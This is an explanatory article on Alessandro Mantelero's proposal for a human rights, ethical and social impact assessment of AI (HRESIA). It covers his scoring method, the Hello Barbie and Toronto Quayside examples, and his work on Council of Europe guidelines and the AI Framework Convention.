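# Alessandro Mantelero on data protection and the human rights impact assessment of AI

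## Who is Alessandro Mantelero, and why does he think data protection law is not enough for AI?

Alessandro Mantelero is associate professor of private law and of law and technology at the Politecnico di Torino, a technical university in Turin, Italy. His main proposal is that anyone who builds or uses an AI system should first assess how it may affect all human rights, not only privacy, and have experts examine its ethical and social effects. He calls this a Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (HRESIA).

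He came to the idea from privacy law. His *Curriculum vitae* lists a law degree and a doctorate in civil law from the University of Turin, and work on data and privacy since the early 2000s. From 2011 to 2017 he was a faculty fellow of the Nexa Center for Internet & Society, an interdisciplinary research centre that opened at the Politecnico in 2006. The center's page on him also lists him as its director of privacy until April 2017, and its programmes for events in 2013 and 2015 give him that title.

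After the fellowship, while working in the university's Department of Management and Production Engineering, Mantelero wrote *AI and Big Data* (2018), the article that introduced HRESIA, and *Beyond Data* (2022), the book that developed it. He kept some ties to Nexa. The centre lists Virt-EU, a European research project on ethics in the design of internet-connected devices, and the Politecnico di Torino names Mantelero as scientific lead for its part of that project from 2017 to 2019. In 2019/20 he began coordinating a master's course on data ethics, which, according to the Nexa Center, he taught with Nexa's co-director Juan Carlos De Martin and with Antonio Vetrò. He presented *Beyond Data* at one of Nexa's Wednesday seminars on 12 October 2022.

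### Data protection and human rights assessments

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. In the EU the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent, for using the data. It must state its purpose in advance and keep the data secure, and people can ask to see what it holds about them. Supervisory authorities in each country decide complaints and issue guidance.

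Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where a planned use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Before starting, the organisation describes the planned use, assesses the risks and sets out how it will reduce them.

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) starts instead from the internationally recognised rights. Assessors work out which of these rights a project could harm, and for whom, then look for ways to prevent or reduce the harm. Mantelero traces the method to environmental impact assessment and development studies. It differs from environmental assessment in that a company can offset carbon emissions by paying for a reduction elsewhere, but cannot offset discrimination against one group by benefiting another.

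Lawyers use "human rights" mostly for rights in international treaties and "fundamental rights" for those in constitutions and the EU Charter. The substance is similar, and Mantelero treats the two terms as equivalent.

### Why consent fails

Mantelero starts with the history of data protection law. The first statutes responded to the large computers used by governments. Ordinary people could not follow what those machines did, so legislators relied on notification, licensing, rights of access and independent authorities, and gave individual consent no role. Consent became central later, when companies began to profile customers and personal data acquired a commercial value. Relying on consent worked reasonably well in the 1980s and 1990s because customers could understand the exchange. For example, an airline recorded their flights and gave them free ones in return.

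Mantelero argues that much of the mainframe era has come back with AI. A few organisations hold the largest datasets and the means to analyse them, and the people in those datasets cannot follow the analysis. People are supposed to consent to a stated purpose, but an organisation often cannot say, when it collects the data, what it will later use them for, because developers build data-intensive systems to find correlations that nobody predicted. It therefore writes either a vague notice or a long one that few readers can understand.

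Even a person who understands the notice may have no real choice, because of what Mantelero calls social lock-in. Someone who leaves a dominant social network loses the contacts they built up there, even if they have a legal right to take their data elsewhere.

Mantelero concludes that people affected by an AI system should no longer have to check whether it respects their rights, just as car buyers do not have to check for themselves that a car is safe. The companies that supply the system and the bodies that adopt it (a city council, for instance) should do that work, supervised by independent authorities.

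This could be seen as paternalistic, since an assessor may rule out a use of data that some people would accept. Mantelero partly concedes this. He defends a "slightly paternalistic approach", arguing that people's freedom to choose is already badly compromised and that publishing the assessment would help them choose better.

Consent is only one of six legal grounds in the GDPR, and the regulation's preamble already discounts it where there is a clear imbalance of power between the person and the organisation. The failure of consent therefore does not by itself show that the law fails. The problem with purposes affects more of the law, because an organisation has to specify its purpose whichever legal ground it relies on.

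### Groups that nobody knows they belong to

Individuals also give consent separately, whereas credit scoring, predictive policing and similar systems sort people into groups. The software may form these groups from shopping habits, online behaviour or networks of acquaintances. People move in and out of the groups without knowing who else is in them, and often without knowing that they exist. Members of a religious minority, by contrast, know that they belong to one, and discrimination law names religion as a protected ground.

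Mantelero gives several examples. A US insurer offered its best rates to drivers who installed a monitoring device, which counted late-night driving against them. This penalised people on low incomes, who are more likely to work night shifts. In Boston, the city used a smartphone app to detect potholes, and poorer and older residents were less likely to own smartphones. (The city noticed the problem and corrected for it.)

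The Boston case supports a stronger argument than the one he makes. The residents who stood to lose were those the app collected no data about, and a law that gives rights to people whose data an organisation processes does little for them.

Mantelero therefore calls for a collective dimension of data protection, in which assessors consider effects on groups and on society, and the groups take part. He presents this as a practical alternative to new legal remedies, which he thinks would be slow to arrive and would differ from country to country. It protects groups less than a legal remedy would, because an assessment does not in itself give them the means to go to court.

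### What a DPIA leaves out

AI can affect rights well beyond privacy, including equality before the law, education, and freedom of expression, assembly and movement. The GDPR's preamble does mention discrimination and "any other significant economic or social disadvantage" among the risks of data processing, but Mantelero objects to how those risks are assessed in practice. He finds that the guidance and templates the French, British and Spanish authorities published for DPIAs concentrate on data quality, data security and the allocation of tasks, and do not deal adequately with the variety of rights at stake. His evidence covers this guidance and these templates, not completed DPIAs, some of which may be better than the templates.

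Mantelero and Esposito (2021), in *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment*, examined the record of the supervisory authorities to find out which rights matter in practice. They wanted a list of rights drawn from real cases, whereas other researchers had imagined scenarios or counted the principles in AI ethics guidelines.

Maria Samantha Esposito, Mantelero's colleague at the Politecnico, researched the decisions and wrote up the findings. Mantelero coordinated the study and wrote the rest of the article, including the account of the method. When he reused the article for *Beyond Data*, he listed in the preface the sections he had written and was drawing on, which did not include the one with this study.

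The study covered documents issued from 1994 to 2020 by the data protection authorities of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, and by the Article 29 Working Party, their former EU-level body. It started with more than 700 documents relevant to human rights, found by searching for terms for devices (such as video surveillance), places (such as the workplace) and kinds of data (such as biometrics). Removing those that repeated the same issue or reasoning left 350: 100 from Italy, 60 from France, 50 from the Working Party, 45 from the UK, 40 from Belgium, 35 from Spain and 20 from Germany. Some are rulings on complaints and others are general guidance.

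These are some of the rights that Esposito found at stake, with typical cases:

| Right | Cases before the authorities |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | Cameras in changing rooms; publication of exam results or personal debts |
| Freedom from discrimination | Estate agents' collection of sensitive data to suit prejudiced owners; insurers' use of genetic data |
| Personal identity | Theft of biometric data, which a person cannot change afterwards |
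| Physical and moral integrity | Microchips under the skin; wearable devices |
| Self-determination | Constant monitoring at work or school; compulsory consent as the price of a service |
| Expression, thought and religion | Targeted political campaigns; cameras in places of worship |
| Assembly and association | Identification of people at a trade union rally; police drones over demonstrations |
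| Confidential communications | Employers' monitoring of staff e-mail |

The authorities seldom analysed these rights at length, preferring to argue from general principles of data protection law, such as proportionality, necessity and transparency. Mantelero sees this as a practical problem, because a developer who reads such a decision cannot tell which interests the authority weighed, or how, and so does not know what to design for.

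The study has limits, several of them acknowledged in the article. Almost none of the cases concern AI directly, because disputes lag behind technology, so the article uses older data-intensive systems as a proxy. The numbers differ between countries partly because the authorities have different powers and search engines. Because the cases were selected for their relevance to human rights, the sample can show which rights come up but not how often authorities consider them.

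### The objection that a DPIA already covers everything

The GDPR refers to risks to the "rights and freedoms of natural persons", without restricting these to privacy. Some scholars have therefore argued that the DPIA can already be used to assess risks to other rights. Mantelero cites work by Kaminski and Malgieri that promotes the DPIA as a general-purpose method, and other work that stretches the GDPR's principle of fair processing to cover AI.

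He accepts the reading of the text, and argues that HRESIA is closer to what the EU legislator intended than current DPIAs are. But he says the phrase gives assessors no guidance, because neither the GDPR nor Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, identifies the rights in question, and the authorities' templates don't identify them either. He also objects to treating everything as part of a broad notion of data protection. Freedom of expression has its own case law and tests, and an assessor who treats it as one more aspect of data processing is likely to overlook them.

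This argument is convincing against DPIAs as the authorities have framed them, but less so against a better DPIA, since an authority could add a list of rights and a method for assessing them to its template at any time. Mantelero and Esposito seem to see this, because they offer their analysis partly as a contribution to carrying out the assessment that the GDPR requires. On this point, the disagreement is more about method than about what the law covers.

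Mantelero thinks ethics is also inadequate as the foundation for assessing AI, because ethical guidelines vary with the tradition behind them and companies may find them a comfortable substitute for binding rules. Human rights, by contrast, are backed by charters, courts and decades of interpretation. But existing human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) were designed for large projects affecting whole regions. He expected much AI to come from small firms with limited projects, for which such an assessment would be far too heavy, so he set out to develop a lighter one.

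### From big data to HRESIA

Mantelero dates the start of this work to 2012, when an Italian law review published his article on big data and the concentration of informational power. He spent two spring terms at the Oxford Internet Institute, in 2013 and 2014, and then published articles on the limits of consent and on collective privacy. His comments on a draft report for the Council of Europe led to an advisory role there.

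Mantelero at first wanted a compulsory assessment that would include social and ethical effects. When he presented it at conferences, people from industry told him that businesses found it too burdensome and complex. In the 2018 article he instead recommended a voluntary model, which he thought organisations were more likely to accept and which fitted existing law better.

The first full version was PESIA (Privacy, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment), developed in the Virt-EU project. It added ethical and social questions to a privacy assessment, but its legal part still dealt largely with data protection. Mantelero presented it at an expert workshop of the UN human rights office in Geneva in 2018. Joe Cannataci, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on privacy, encouraged him to look beyond data protection to human rights in general. Discussions at a meeting of the EU Agency for Fundamental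 Rights a few days later also encouraged this broader approach, which led to HRESIA.

Mantelero's 2021 article with Esposito contained an early version of the human rights part of the model. *Beyond Data* followed in 2022 as an open access book, and he later applied the argument to EU legislation in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). Cannataci wrote the foreword to *Beyond Data*. He is not a neutral judge, because he suggested the change of direction himself, but his praise is measured. He writes that a work of this length could not show that HRESIA is useful for every kind of AI, and he hopes that other scholars will apply it to the many problems it does not address.

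## How does his model assess an AI system?

HRESIA has two layers. In the human rights layer, assessors use questionnaires and risk tables to estimate how badly a system could affect each right. In the ethical and social layer, experts and the people affected discuss questions the law leaves open, such as whether residents want a city full of sensors even if the sensors are legal. The human rights layer comes first, since there is no point in asking whether people would accept a system that violates their rights.

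The methods differ because an assessor can compare a product with treaties and court decisions on freedom of expression, but nobody has written down what a particular community thinks of predictive policing. In *AI and Big Data*, Mantelero planned a self-assessment questionnaire alongside an expert committee. In *Beyond Data*, he relies on questionnaires mainly for human rights and finds them of little use on ethical and social questions without experts who know the community.

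### Planning and scoping

The HRIA starts with desk research. Assessors describe the product, the data it collects and the countries where the company will sell it. They list the rights it might affect, with the relevant laws and court decisions, and check what safeguards the developer and its suppliers already have. They also identify the rightsholders and anyone else worth consulting. A smart city project then needs extensive fieldwork, but for a single product, most of the evidence comes from its features and stakeholders' comments.

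Mantelero illustrates his model with Hello Barbie, an internet-connected doll made by Mattel. A child talked to the doll while holding down a button on its belt. Software run by Mattel's partner ToyTalk interpreted the recording and picked a reply from more than 8,000 lines that writers had prepared. Parents could listen to the recordings, share them or delete them.

The rightsholders were the children, their parents, and third parties such as friends who played with the doll. Mattel and ToyTalk were responsible for respecting their rights. Mantelero identifies three areas of concern: privacy and data protection (which he scores together), freedom of thought, and psychological and physical safety.

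### The scoring

Assessors score each right separately on four variables:

| Variable | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) | 4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Improbable | Possible | Probable | Highly likely |
| Exposure (share of the relevant group) | Few people | Some | Most | Almost all |
| Gravity of the harm | Minor | Significant | Serious | Serious, perhaps irreversible |
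| Effort to overcome it | No real difficulty, e.g. annoyance | Some difficulty, e.g. extra costs or stress | Serious difficulty, e.g. financial loss or worse health | Perhaps impossible, e.g. lasting illness or death |

The scale has four steps so that assessors cannot settle on a middle value. They look up probability and exposure in one table to find the likelihood, and gravity and effort in another to find the severity. These are the 2022 tables, which he revised in 2024:

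| Likelihood | Probability 1 | Probability 2 | Probability 3 | Probability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Exposure 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Exposure 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Exposure 4 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 15 |

| Severity | Gravity 1 | Gravity 2 | Gravity 3 | Gravity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Effort 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Effort 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
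| Effort 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The scores do not come from simple multiplication. A harm that is highly likely but threatens only some people scores 9, while a merely possible harm that threatens almost everyone scores 7. Mantelero does not explain this choice. He also lets assessors adjust the likelihood table to suit the system and the feedback they receive, which makes assessments harder to compare.

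Each score falls into a band from low to very high. A third table combines the likelihood and severity bands into an overall impact on the right. For example, a very high likelihood and a medium severity make a high impact. Assessors plot the results on a radial graph with one axis for each right, so developers can see which problem to tackle first. Assessors could also average the impacts into a single figure, which might suit AI laws that refer to a system's overall risk, but Mantelero considers an average imprecise because it treats all rights as equally important.

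Some risks are then excluded on legal grounds, for instance because the law requires the feature that causes them. The developer adopts measures to mitigate the others, and the assessors score the product again. They can repeat this until the remaining risk is acceptable. The method does not define an acceptable level; Mantelero expected future AI laws to set thresholds.

The scores are expert judgements informed by case law and research, so they indicate a range of risk rather than measure it. When a technology is too uncertain for experts to estimate the harm, Mantelero recommends precaution, such as banning or restricting some uses of facial recognition. Developers may still be able to continue their research until a proper assessment becomes possible.

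### Scoring Hello Barbie

For privacy, Mantelero scores probability at 3, because the doll recorded long and largely unsupervised conversations, and exposure at 4, because this applied to every user. The resulting likelihood is 12, or very high. He scores gravity at 3, since young children might reveal sensitive information, and effort at 2, since parents could delete recordings and talk to the child. Severity is then 5, or medium, and the overall impact is high.

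He then imagines an improved design. The speech functions would stay off until a parent activated them, and the doll would avoid questions that invite personal details. (Mattel said Hello Barbie did not ask for children's names, but in one reported exchange it asked for a child's middle name.) The company would not use conversations for marketing, and would improve encryption and authentication. These measures reduce probability and exposure to 1 and gravity to 2. Effort stays at 2 because someone could still hack the doll. The impact falls to medium.

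The concern about freedom of thought is that the doll passes on values the parents have not chosen. One of its lines was "It's so cool that you want to be a mom someday". Parents can look through a book before buying it, but few would read the doll's 8,000 lines of dialogue. Mantelero proposes a more diverse team of writers, visual maps of the content, and settings that let parents change the values the doll expresses.

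On safety, he considers the possibility that a hacker could take over the doll and speak to the child. Stronger security makes this less likely but no less severe. The full results are as follows, with the scores for the two variables before each arrow:

| Right | Stage | Likelihood | Severity | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | Before | 3, 4 → 12 (very high) | 3, 2 → 5 (medium) | High |
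| | After | 1, 1 → 1 (low) | 2, 2 → 3 (medium) | Medium |
| Freedom of thought | Before | 2, 2 → 3 (medium) | 1, 1 → 1 (low) | Medium |
| | After | 1, 2 → 2 (low) | 1, 1 → 1 (low) | Low |
| Psychological and physical safety | Before | 2, 1 → 2 (low) | 2, 2 → 3 (medium) | Medium |
| | After | 1, 1 → 1 (low) | 2, 2 → 3 (medium) | Medium |

In the book, Mantelero writes that the measures reduce the likelihood for privacy to low, which is correct for scores of 1 and 1, but his table of results mistakenly lists it as medium. He repeated the mismatch in slides for a symposium in Oslo in September 2022. The final impact is medium either way.

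The example shows that an assessor can follow the method from a product description to a ranked list of problems. It is weak evidence that the method would have caught those problems in time. The assessment is hypothetical, and Mantelero wrote it after Mattel withdrew the doll over security concerns. He inferred the views of parents and children from published reactions instead of consulting them. He says the doll's history confirms his ranking, but he knew that history when he chose the scores.

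The result on safety is also awkward, because hacking was one of the main reasons for the doll's withdrawal, yet the model's impact rating for safety is only medium, both before and after mitigation. Under a law that blocked only high risks, Mattel could have kept selling the improved doll.

Another assessor might also have chosen different scores. Mantelero gives freedom of thought an exposure of 2 because most of the doll's values are widely shared. But every child heard lines from the same script, so an assessor who followed his reasoning on privacy could choose 4, which would raise the initial likelihood score from 3 to 7. His scores also reflect a prepared script that had already removed much of the danger. He notes that the risk would be much higher if the doll composed its own replies from web searches, so the scores don't apply to toys that generate what they say.

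### What separate assessments miss: Toronto

In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a corporation set up by three levels of Canadian government, hired Sidewalk Labs to plan a new district called Quayside. Sidewalk Labs was a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its plan covered transport, construction, social services, energy and the use of data in public decisions.

Mantelero uses the project to show what assessors would miss if they examined each technology separately. They might find every sensor and service acceptable and still overlook the power of a company that coordinated all of them. He does not score the project, because a proper HRIA would need a team working locally for a long time. One HRIA, for the Bisha mine in Eritrea, started in July 2013 and produced its final report in February 2014.

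Sidewalk Labs also proposed an Urban Data Trust, a five-member board that would approve the collection and use of data in the district. Its members would have been a data expert and one representative each from the community, the public sector, universities and business. Anyone who wanted to use the data would have had to comply with the trust's requirements as well as Canadian privacy law. Mantelero objects that this would have put a private arrangement in charge of matters that belong to democratic institutions. Residents cannot easily opt out of technology built into their streets. The planners abandoned the trust after criticism, and the project has ended.

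For projects on this scale, he adds an integrated assessment to the assessments of individual components. The assessors interview residents and other affected people. His model also includes monitoring and a complaints procedure after the launch. The findings also help answer what he calls "Question Zero", whether to use AI at all.

Mantelero would let a manufacturer assess its own doll, but he considers self-assessment inadequate for a project as large and complex as Toronto's Quayside. Such a project needs a multidisciplinary team with no legal or material ties to anyone involved. Otherwise, in a case like this, the company would be judging whether it should have so much influence over the city. The team should publish its findings in plain language, though it may put commercial secrets in a confidential annex. He offers no table for combining the components' scores, so the team has to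 judge the cumulative effect itself.

### Four objections to ethics guidelines

Some choices remain even when a project respects every right. A society has to decide, for example, whether it wants AI to select university students or patients for intensive care. Companies and public bodies have published many ethical guidelines for such questions, and Mantelero raises four objections to them.

AI ethics guidelines create uncertainty because they present legal duties as ethical ones. The law already requires privacy, product safety and non-discrimination, but a company that reads about them in a list of principles may treat them as optional. Mantelero finds that most of the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI already exist in law.

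Because guidelines also rest on different philosophical traditions, a developer who judges actions by their consequences may reach a different conclusion from one who judges them by duty. Values vary between communities too, so guidelines written in one place may not suit another.

His last objection is that authors may apply principles from medicine where they do not fit. US review boards did this when they extended rules designed for medical experiments to the social sciences. The doctor's duty to do no harm to patients, for example, does not suit a system for detecting crime, which may legitimately harm offenders.

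Mantelero checks this last objection against existing surveys of guidelines and finds only a limited risk. In one survey, Jobin and colleagues found that 73 of 84 documents mentioned transparency and 60 mentioned non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm. Most of the common values already had a legal form, which supports his complaint about uncertainty more than his complaint about medicine.

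The objection about local values needs some care, because Mantelero concedes that countries also apply human rights differently, within limits set by treaties and courts. The ethical and social layer of his model also depends on local values, but there the experts have to identify those values in each case.

### Lessons from medicine, research and companies

Mantelero looks to medicine and research for ways of organising this work. He has sat on ethics panels for the agency that runs the European Research Council's grants. For each round of proposals, the agency appoints experts who can approve a project, attach conditions or demand a further assessment. The agency's staff later check that researchers have complied.

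He values this continued monitoring because AI systems change after their release. But the panels meet only after other experts have selected the projects on scientific merit. Applicants therefore tend to leave ethics until last, and a panel may hesitate to block a promising project. Experts may also be lenient toward research in their own field. He wants AI committees to examine the technical design and its social effects together from the start.

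Another problem with hospital ethics committees, which advise on difficult cases, is that doctors may leave the hard decisions to them. Some hospitals instead bring together everyone involved in a case, with a facilitator who helps them discuss it but has no authority to decide. Mantelero suggests that AI developers could hold similar discussions.

He is more critical of the ethics boards that technology companies had set up by 2021. Facebook's Oversight Board can overrule the company, but only on content moderation. It reviewed seven cases in 2020, when Facebook was moderating three million posts a day. It mostly checks whether Facebook has followed its own rules, and does not examine the network's design or advertising.

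The board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, reviews products during development, and the company has changed some of them on the board's advice. But Axon is free to reject that advice. In 2018, 42 organisations complained that the process did not centre on the people who live in heavily policed communities.

Mantelero found less to assess at other companies. SAP and Arena Analytics described their boards' tasks but did not document any effect on their products. Salesforce and IBM did not publish their boards' members' names. He concludes that a board needs independent and respected members, open procedures and access to information, and that companies should account for what they do with its advice.

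### Who should sit on an expert committee?

Mantelero's expert committee would include human rights specialists for the HRIA, social scientists and ethicists for the ethical and social layer, and people who know the field where the system will be used. Its size depends on how complex the system is, and small companies could share a committee.

The committee considers whether the system fits the community's values and whether there is a reasonable alternative. With cameras meant to prevent crime, for instance, it should ask whether the city would do more good by spending the money on social support.

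A committee made up mostly of employees may favour the company's interests, but developers may ignore outsiders who do not know their work. Mantelero therefore proposes adding an internal adviser with a broad background in social science. The adviser works with the developers daily, reports directly to senior management and takes the hardest questions to the committee.

Mantelero generally prefers to consult the people affected by an AI system through interviews and focus groups, rather than include them in the assessment team the way research ethics committees often include lay members. Many of those affected are scattered and belong to no organisation, and assessors may not know who they are until they have done some analysis. Where the group is obvious, such as students applying through an AI admissions system, its members can join the team from the beginning.

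People who volunteer for consultations tend to be wealthier and better educated than the general population, and a company may steer them towards the answer it wants. Mantelero would therefore make the committee, not the developer, responsible for the assessment. He would also limit the number of meetings, since people lose interest and consultation costs money.

He suggests that a committee could be compulsory when public bodies use AI to exercise their powers, because citizens often cannot opt out. It would be voluntary for private companies. He does not settle whether its decisions should be binding, because binding decisions have more effect but may make developers feel less responsible. A company could ignore a purely advisory committee, as Axon can ignore its board.

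## What did he contribute to the Council of Europe's work on data and AI?

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation founded in 1949 and separate from the European Union. It has 46 member states, including every EU country and others such as the United Kingdom and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, which can pass laws that bind its members directly, the Council drafts treaties that bind only the states that ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights hears complaints under it.

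Convention 108 (1981) was the first international treaty on data protection. States outside Europe can join, and 53 countries had ratified it by early 2019, according to Mondaq's *Council Of Europe Releases Guidelines On Artificial Intelligence And Data Protection*. Its Consultative Committee, where those states have representatives, helps them apply it. The committee issues non-binding guidelines on what the treaty's general principles mean for a particular technology or sector.

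Mantelero came to advise this committee after posting several comments online on a draft report about big data, which Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian legal philosopher, was writing for the Council. In the preface to *Beyond Data*, he recalls that these comments led to his work as an adviser. He advised first on big data and later on AI, and in October 2021 he described the collaboration as ongoing.

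### The 2017 guidelines on big data

His role is clearest in the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals* (2017). According to a footnote, he prepared the first draft and the later versions. Other people could still influence the text. In November 2016 the Council gave members of its media and information society committee two weeks to comment on a draft (message forwarded by Franklin, 2016). The Consultative Committee then consulted its 50 voting members in writing. Germany and Ireland objected, while Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg abstained. The published text does not give their reasons.

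Under the guidelines, an organisation that plans to use big data should assess the legal, social and ethical impact, including on equal treatment. It should design safeguards against the risks it finds, check that they work, and review the assessment regularly. The assessors need expertise in all of these areas, and governments should encourage the involvement of people the project may affect. The organisation should publish the results, but it can put secret information in an annex that only the supervisory authority may read. Mantelero later included a similar annex in HRESIA.

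The guidelines also recommend that governments take a precautionary approach to big data. Mantelero (2017), in *Towards a big data regulation based on social and ethical values*, argues that this approach could be the default because the uses of big data are obscure and its effects on society could be large.

Assessors decide which values count by starting with international human rights charters and then considering the values of the community concerned. If the impact on ethical values is high, the organisation could ask an independent ethics committee to identify the values at stake in that project. These three layers are an early form of HRESIA's division between universal rights and local values.

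The guidelines retain consent but reflect Mantelero's doubts about it. People must receive the results of the assessment before they agree, perhaps through an interface that simulates what will happen to them. Where one side has much more power, the organisation should show that this did not affect the person's choice. If there are signs of discrimination, it should also show that it has not discriminated.

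In his article, Mantelero writes that the Council adopted PESIA, his earlier assessment model, in these guidelines. The guidelines cover the same three kinds of impact but do not use the name PESIA, and he notes that the model was still at an early stage. The committee therefore endorsed the idea of a broader assessment before a full method existed. Mantelero also concedes that the guidelines disappointed some organisations, which wanted specific answers for their own fields, such as health care.

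### The 2019 report and guidelines on AI

Mantelero next wrote a report on AI for the same committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection: Challenges and Possible Remedies*. A version existed by October 2018. On 25 January 2019 the committee adopted guidelines on AI, and the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019) contains the report and the guidelines.

The report carries a disclaimer that its opinions are Mantelero's own, although the Council of Europe's announcement of the guidelines, *New Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, quotes the report as a statement by the committee. The guidelines are the committee's own text and name no drafter, but a footnote states that they "follow and build on" his report, which is direct evidence of his influence.

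In much of the report, Mantelero extends the 2017 guidelines to AI. One of his newer arguments is that a human decision-maker is not a sufficient safeguard, because an official may trust a recommendation because it looks mathematical, or fear punishment for ignoring it if something goes wrong. He therefore distinguishes people who are really free to disagree with the system from those who only appear to be.

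He also rejects the defence that biased AI is acceptable because humans are biased too, and he gives four reasons:

- A badly designed system repeats its error on everyone in a similar position, whereas a human error affects one case.
- AI made more errors than people in most complicated decisions.
- Society is readier to excuse human mistakes.
- A simple count of the people harmed ignores who they are and how badly they suffer.

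The second reason depended on the systems of 2018 and has weakened as AI has improved, but the first and last do not depend on error rates. Even a system that makes fewer mistakes than people do could concentrate those mistakes on one group.

The guidelines recommend that developers assess possible harm to human rights before it occurs, look for hidden bias at every stage, and use no more personal data than they need. Developers should also tell people when they are dealing with AI, and consult independent experts and affected groups. The guidelines advise lawmakers to fund supervisory authorities properly, encourage them to cooperate with other regulators, and involve the public in deciding what role AI should have.

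A comparison of the two texts shows what the committee did with Mantelero's main proposals:

| Proposal in the report | Text of the guidelines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Assess effects on all rights, and on social and ethical values | Much the same, with a precautionary approach | Adopted |
| Protect people's freedom to reject an AI recommendation | Much the same | Adopted |
| Monitor algorithms after release, as drug companies monitor medicines | "Algorithm vigilance" by developers, with support from authorities | Adopted |
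| Public buyers may require transparency and a prior assessment | Public buyers should require both, and vigilance too | Strengthened |
| A right to a version of a product without AI | Encouragement to offer feasible alternatives | Weakened |
| Mandatory requirements for appointing ethics committee members | Encouragement to consult expert committees, and unspecified mechanisms to keep them independent | Weakened |
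| Contract terms that limit trade secrecy so that auditors can examine public-sector AI | Protection for legally recognised confidentiality | Dropped |
| Producer liability for harm caused by algorithms | None | Dropped |
| Attention to employers' use of AI to monitor staff | None | Dropped |

The committee kept his approach to assessment almost intact, but generally softened or omitted proposals that would have given people enforceable claims or exposed companies' secrets. The omission of liability is the least surprising, because Mantelero wrote that liability was normally a matter for national legislators. For public procurement, the committee made suppliers' duties firmer but left out the contract terms that would have helped outsiders check whether suppliers had met those duties.

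The guidelines also include a right to object to technologies that influence people's opinions and personal development. The report warns about hidden nudging but does not propose this right.

### Principles from existing treaties

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). According to the Council of Europe, the new committee was to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Mantelero wrote a paper for the resulting feasibility study, which CAHAI agreed in December 2020.

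The final version of Mantelero (2020), *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments*, is dated 15 June 2020. It also appeared that year in *Towards regulation of AI systems*, a volume of expert contributions prepared for the committee. Like the 2019 report, it carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily those of the committee or the Council. It was an official contribution to the study, but this alone does not show which of his recommendations the committee accepted.

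Mantelero begins with treaties that states have already accepted. He identifies the principles in them that matter for AI, then restates those principles to fit the technology, because the treaties' drafters had other problems in mind. He develops this approach in *Regulating AI within the Human Rights Framework* (2020) and in chapter 4 of *Beyond Data*, where he concentrates on data protection and biomedicine. His main sources are Convention 108 and the Oviedo Convention, the Council's treaty on human rights and biomedicine.

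He had already argued for principles in the 2019 report, on the grounds that detailed legislation reacts too slowly to technical change, whereas courts and regulators can reinterpret a principle. Principles also leave room for differences between countries, which matters in an organisation with 46 members. But they give developers little practical guidance, a complaint he himself made about the decisions of data protection authorities. Principles therefore need an assessment method to go with them.

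Biomedicine is useful because its regulators have long dealt with uncertain risks to people. He based his proposal for algorithm vigilance on the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale. Clinical trials gave him a model for combining general rules with a committee that examines each project. The Oviedo Convention also provides that the interests of the human being prevail over the sole interest of society or science. That principle transfers fairly easily to AI, and the 2019 report contains a similar one, that efficiency should not prevail over people's rights.

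Other medical principles, such as informed consent, are harder to transfer to AI, and Mantelero objects to ethics guidelines that borrow from medicine without adjustment. His method avoids part of this problem because he adapts binding law, but the adaptation still depends on his judgement about which medical principles suit AI.

PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, also looked to these two treaties, naming both as relevant to AI in health care when it called for a dedicated legal instrument. So their appearance in later Council documents would not by itself be evidence of Mantelero's influence.

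In chapter 4 of *Beyond Data*, Mantelero compares the Council's plans with the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. He says the Council's approach to risk centres on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, while the Commission's focuses on conformity, meaning compliance with requirements set in advance. He finds weaknesses in both when he compares them with standard impact assessments.

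Regulators wanted to treat AI systems differently according to their level of risk, and some proposals recommended a human rights impact assessment. Mantelero's main objection is that the proposals did not provide an adequate way to estimate the size of an impact, so an assessor could not reliably tell whether a system crossed a risk threshold. He offers HRESIA as a way to carry out such proposals, not to replace them. The book appeared two years before the Council finished its treaty, so these comments concern the earlier plans.

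### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council adopted its AI treaty, the Framework Convention, in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and unlike the 2017 and 2019 guidelines, it will create obligations for the states that ratify it.

Article 16 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must consider the severity and probability of the effects and, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights may be affected. They must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban.

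Mantelero had recommended most of these elements, but so had others, and many were standard in human rights impact assessment before he wrote about AI. The article does not show that the drafters took them from him. It contains no scoring scale or risk tables, and lets each party choose its own measures. The Council has since produced a separate, non-binding assessment method called HUDERIA.

The treaty is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from its member states, and then a wait of at least three months. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not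 count towards those three. The treaty therefore cannot take effect before 2027.

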